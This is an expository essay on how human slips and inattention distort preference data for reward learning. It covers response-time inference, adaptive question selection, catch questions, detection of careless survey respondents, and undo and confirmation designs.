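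People tend to choose faster when one option looks much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this regularity to infer preferences without assuming a particular error distribution. Choices alone aren't enough to do that. Suppose A looks better by 1 unit on 60% of occasions, and B looks better by 10 units on the other 40%. Most choices favour A, but on average B is better by 3.4 units. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this can't happen. Response times can reveal it, because the choices of B should be unusually fast.

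Let p be the share of choices that favour A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that people make within t seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is at least as good as B on average if

F_B(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_A(t) for every t.

For any time limit, A must have been chosen at least as often as B within that limit. The proof requires that a larger perceived difference in value always leads to a faster choice, and that this relation is the same whichever option looks better. It also requires the errors in perceived value to average zero. Response times may contain other noise if it is unrelated to the perceived values.

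A fast slip violates these conditions, because a quick click is supposed to indicate a strong preference. Suppose 980 of 1,000 choices favour A and the other 20 are misclicks on B made in under a second. If only 10 of the choices of A were that fast, B leads by 20 to 10 after one second, so the condition fails even though 98% of the choices favoured A. If the misclicks had taken as long as the other choices, A would have led throughout.

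Fast slips can prevent a conclusion but can't reverse it, because the condition can never establish a preference for the option that people chose less often. Fast random clicks do less harm than fast misclicks, since they fall equally on both options and on average leave A ahead. An analyst could also set a minimum reading time in advance and discard any faster choices.

Slips are a greater problem for another result in the same paper. If the errors are symmetric, researchers can also use response times to rank two options that nobody compared directly, based on how quickly people chose a third option over each of them. The right measure is the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for the third option, where p is how often people chose it. If people chose it 98% of the time, this is the 2nd percentile, so the result depends on the fastest clicks, which are the most likely to be accidents.

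Researchers have begun to use response times in reward learning too. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a drift-diffusion process, in which noisy evidence drifts towards the better option and the person chooses when it reaches one of two boundaries. The speed of the drift equals the difference in reward. In the version that the paper uses, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model, and the value gap is

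d = average choice / (2 × average response time),

where a choice of the better option counts as 1 and a choice of the worse one as −1, and time is in the model's own units.

This formula is much less sensitive to flipped labels than a fit to choices alone. With a true gap of 10 and a flip rate of 5%, it gives 9.0, while the Bradley–Terry model gives 2.94. But it is very sensitive to delays. If a rater leaves the desk during one comparison in a hundred, making it take a hundred times as long as usual, the average time doubles and the estimated gap falls to 5. Reading time also lowers the estimate unless the analyst subtracts it, and it may be most of the total on obvious pairs. Using medians or capping long times would reduce the effect of interruptions, but the formula would no longer hold exactly.

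According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), standard preference data sets for language models do not yet include response times, although recording them would take little extra work. Collecting them seems worthwhile even for developers who don't trust the drift-diffusion model, since very fast and very slow choices can at least help identify lapses.

### When a program chooses the questions

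Adaptive methods, which use earlier answers to choose each question, can save a lot of effort. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a program to classify words as positive or negative, using simulated raters based on human data. Choosing the type of question that gave the most information per second cut learning time by more than 57% compared with adaptive questioning that used only labels. Their model of how people choose words from a list assumes Boltzmann errors and has no lapse rate.

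An early slip can lead a program to ask its later questions in the wrong range. Suppose a program is looking for the longest answer a user will accept, between 0 and 1,000 words, and halves the range with each question. The user's limit is 300 words, but they slip on the first question and accept 500. The program then searches only between 500 and 1,000. The user truthfully rejects every later length, and after ten questions the estimate is about 500. A slip on the tenth question would have moved the estimate by no more than 2 words. A program that allows for errors can return to the lower half of the range, but under the Bradley–Terry model it can need many answers to undo a slip on an obvious question.

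In both preference learning and perception experiments, adaptive methods ask few questions easy enough to reveal lapses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a question whose options differ in utility by 10 yields less than a thousandth of a bit of information, while a close call yields up to one bit. A program that maximizes information will therefore avoid questions with obvious answers. Developers can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the questions for such easy ones, known as catch questions.

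Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested what happens when a program uses the wrong model of people's choices to select questions. They simulated people accepting or rejecting gambles, and the program's model was expected utility theory. When the simulated people followed that theory, adaptive questions led to accurate predictions faster than random ones. When they followed prospect theory instead, adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones across the full set of gambles, even after 100 questions. The problem was smaller when the model included more noise than the simulated choices had. Sloman and colleagues also suggest adding exploratory questions that the program would not have chosen.

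The mistake in those simulations concerned how people value gambles, not how often they lapse. Omitting the lapse rate is also an error in the model, so it would probably cause similar trouble, but the experiment does not test that.

Adaptive methods aren't always worse at recognising careless people. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated a test of depth vision with 60, 90 or 120 trials. Some simulated participants answered entirely at random, and the researchers counted how often each method wrongly classed them as having measurable depth vision. This happened at most 1.1% of the time when the methods assumed that performance only improves as the depth signal gets stronger.

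Some real people get worse again when the signal is very strong, so Chopin and colleagues also tested versions that allowed for this. In these tests, the one non-adaptive method missed random responders 56–63% of the time. Two adaptive methods missed them 21–34% of the time, and the other three missed about 4% with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120. Allowing more shapes for the curve makes it easier for random answers to look like real ability. A preference model that allows for many kinds of taste could have the same problem with careless raters.

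Each adaptive method began with twelve fixed trials that ran from very strong signals to weak ones, which helped somewhat. The simulations cover only people who answer at random throughout, so they don't show how well any of these methods would detect someone who slips on 2% of trials. All the methods also fixed the ceiling error at 1.75% instead of estimating it.

### Detecting inattentive people

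Catch questions in surveys are usually attention checks. Their failure rates vary widely, so the same person can look attentive or careless depending on the check. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) describes a survey about COVID-19 misinformation in which 853 people faced four checks. The number who failed each check ranged from 68 to 636. In total, 686 people failed at least one check but only 28 failed all four, so the share counted as inattentive is 80% if one failure is enough and 3% if all four are required.

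Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis tried to find inattentive people in nine data sets without using the checks, which served only to test the results. One of their methods learns which answers tend to go together and ranks people by how improbable their full set of answers is. These are its results for five of the surveys:

| Survey | People who failed a check | Share of flagged people who had failed | AUC |
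|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes | 975 of 2,725 (36%) | 69% | 0.80 |
| Releasing prisoners during the pandemic | 173 of 860 (20%) | 48% | 0.74 |
| Online workers' experiences | 248 of 2,277 (11%) | 21% | 0.57 |
| Personality | 6 of 308 (2%) | 50% | 0.88 |
| COVID-19 misinformation | 686 of 853 (80%) | 80% | 0.53 |

In each survey, the method flagged the same number of people as had failed a check. AUC is the probability that someone who failed a check looks more suspicious than someone who passed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the misinformation survey, flagging people at random would also have been right 80% of the time. The method did much better in the political attitudes survey, where the 100 most suspicious people had all failed a check.

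Careless answers were easiest to detect in surveys whose questions overlapped, so that one answer helped to predict another. The number of people or questions made little difference. This suggests preference data would be easier to check if each rater judged several related pairs, though the evidence comes from only nine surveys. Another method, a neural network that learns to reproduce people's answers, worked better when each training step left out the strangest 10–15% of responses, because this stopped it from learning the careless answers too.

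Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis argue that the neural network won't flag a minority with unusual but consistent views, because it can learn their answers. This argument is less reassuring for the method in the table, which ranks people by how typical their answers are. The attention checks can't show whether such people get flagged, because they don't identify who has unusual views. When someone has a high suspicion score, it would be safer to give them more catch questions than to delete their answers.

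### Confirmation steps and undo buttons

Raters often notice when they have misclicked. An undo button lets them correct the error, and if the system keeps both clicks, developers get a record of the slips that raters noticed. They could use it to check whether slips are as common on obvious pairs as on close ones, as they would be if the flip rate were constant. The record would miss slips that raters don't notice, and it would include some changes of mind, though these probably take longer than correcting a misclick.

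With a confirmation step, raters approve every choice they make. At a slip rate of 1%, they would confirm about 100 choices for each slip they could catch. If each confirmation takes one second, 100 confirmations take as long as 20 more comparisons at five seconds each. Raters may also start to confirm out of habit, without checking their choices.

Asking for confirmation only when the reward model gave a choice a low probability would save time, but raters would then get a second chance only when they chose against the model's prediction. The corrections would all move the data towards the model's current estimates, and people with unusual preferences would repeatedly be asked to reconsider. Asking about a random sample of choices avoids both problems. Developers could test whether either feature reduces slips by giving it to a random half of the raters and comparing the two groups' errors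 on catch questions.
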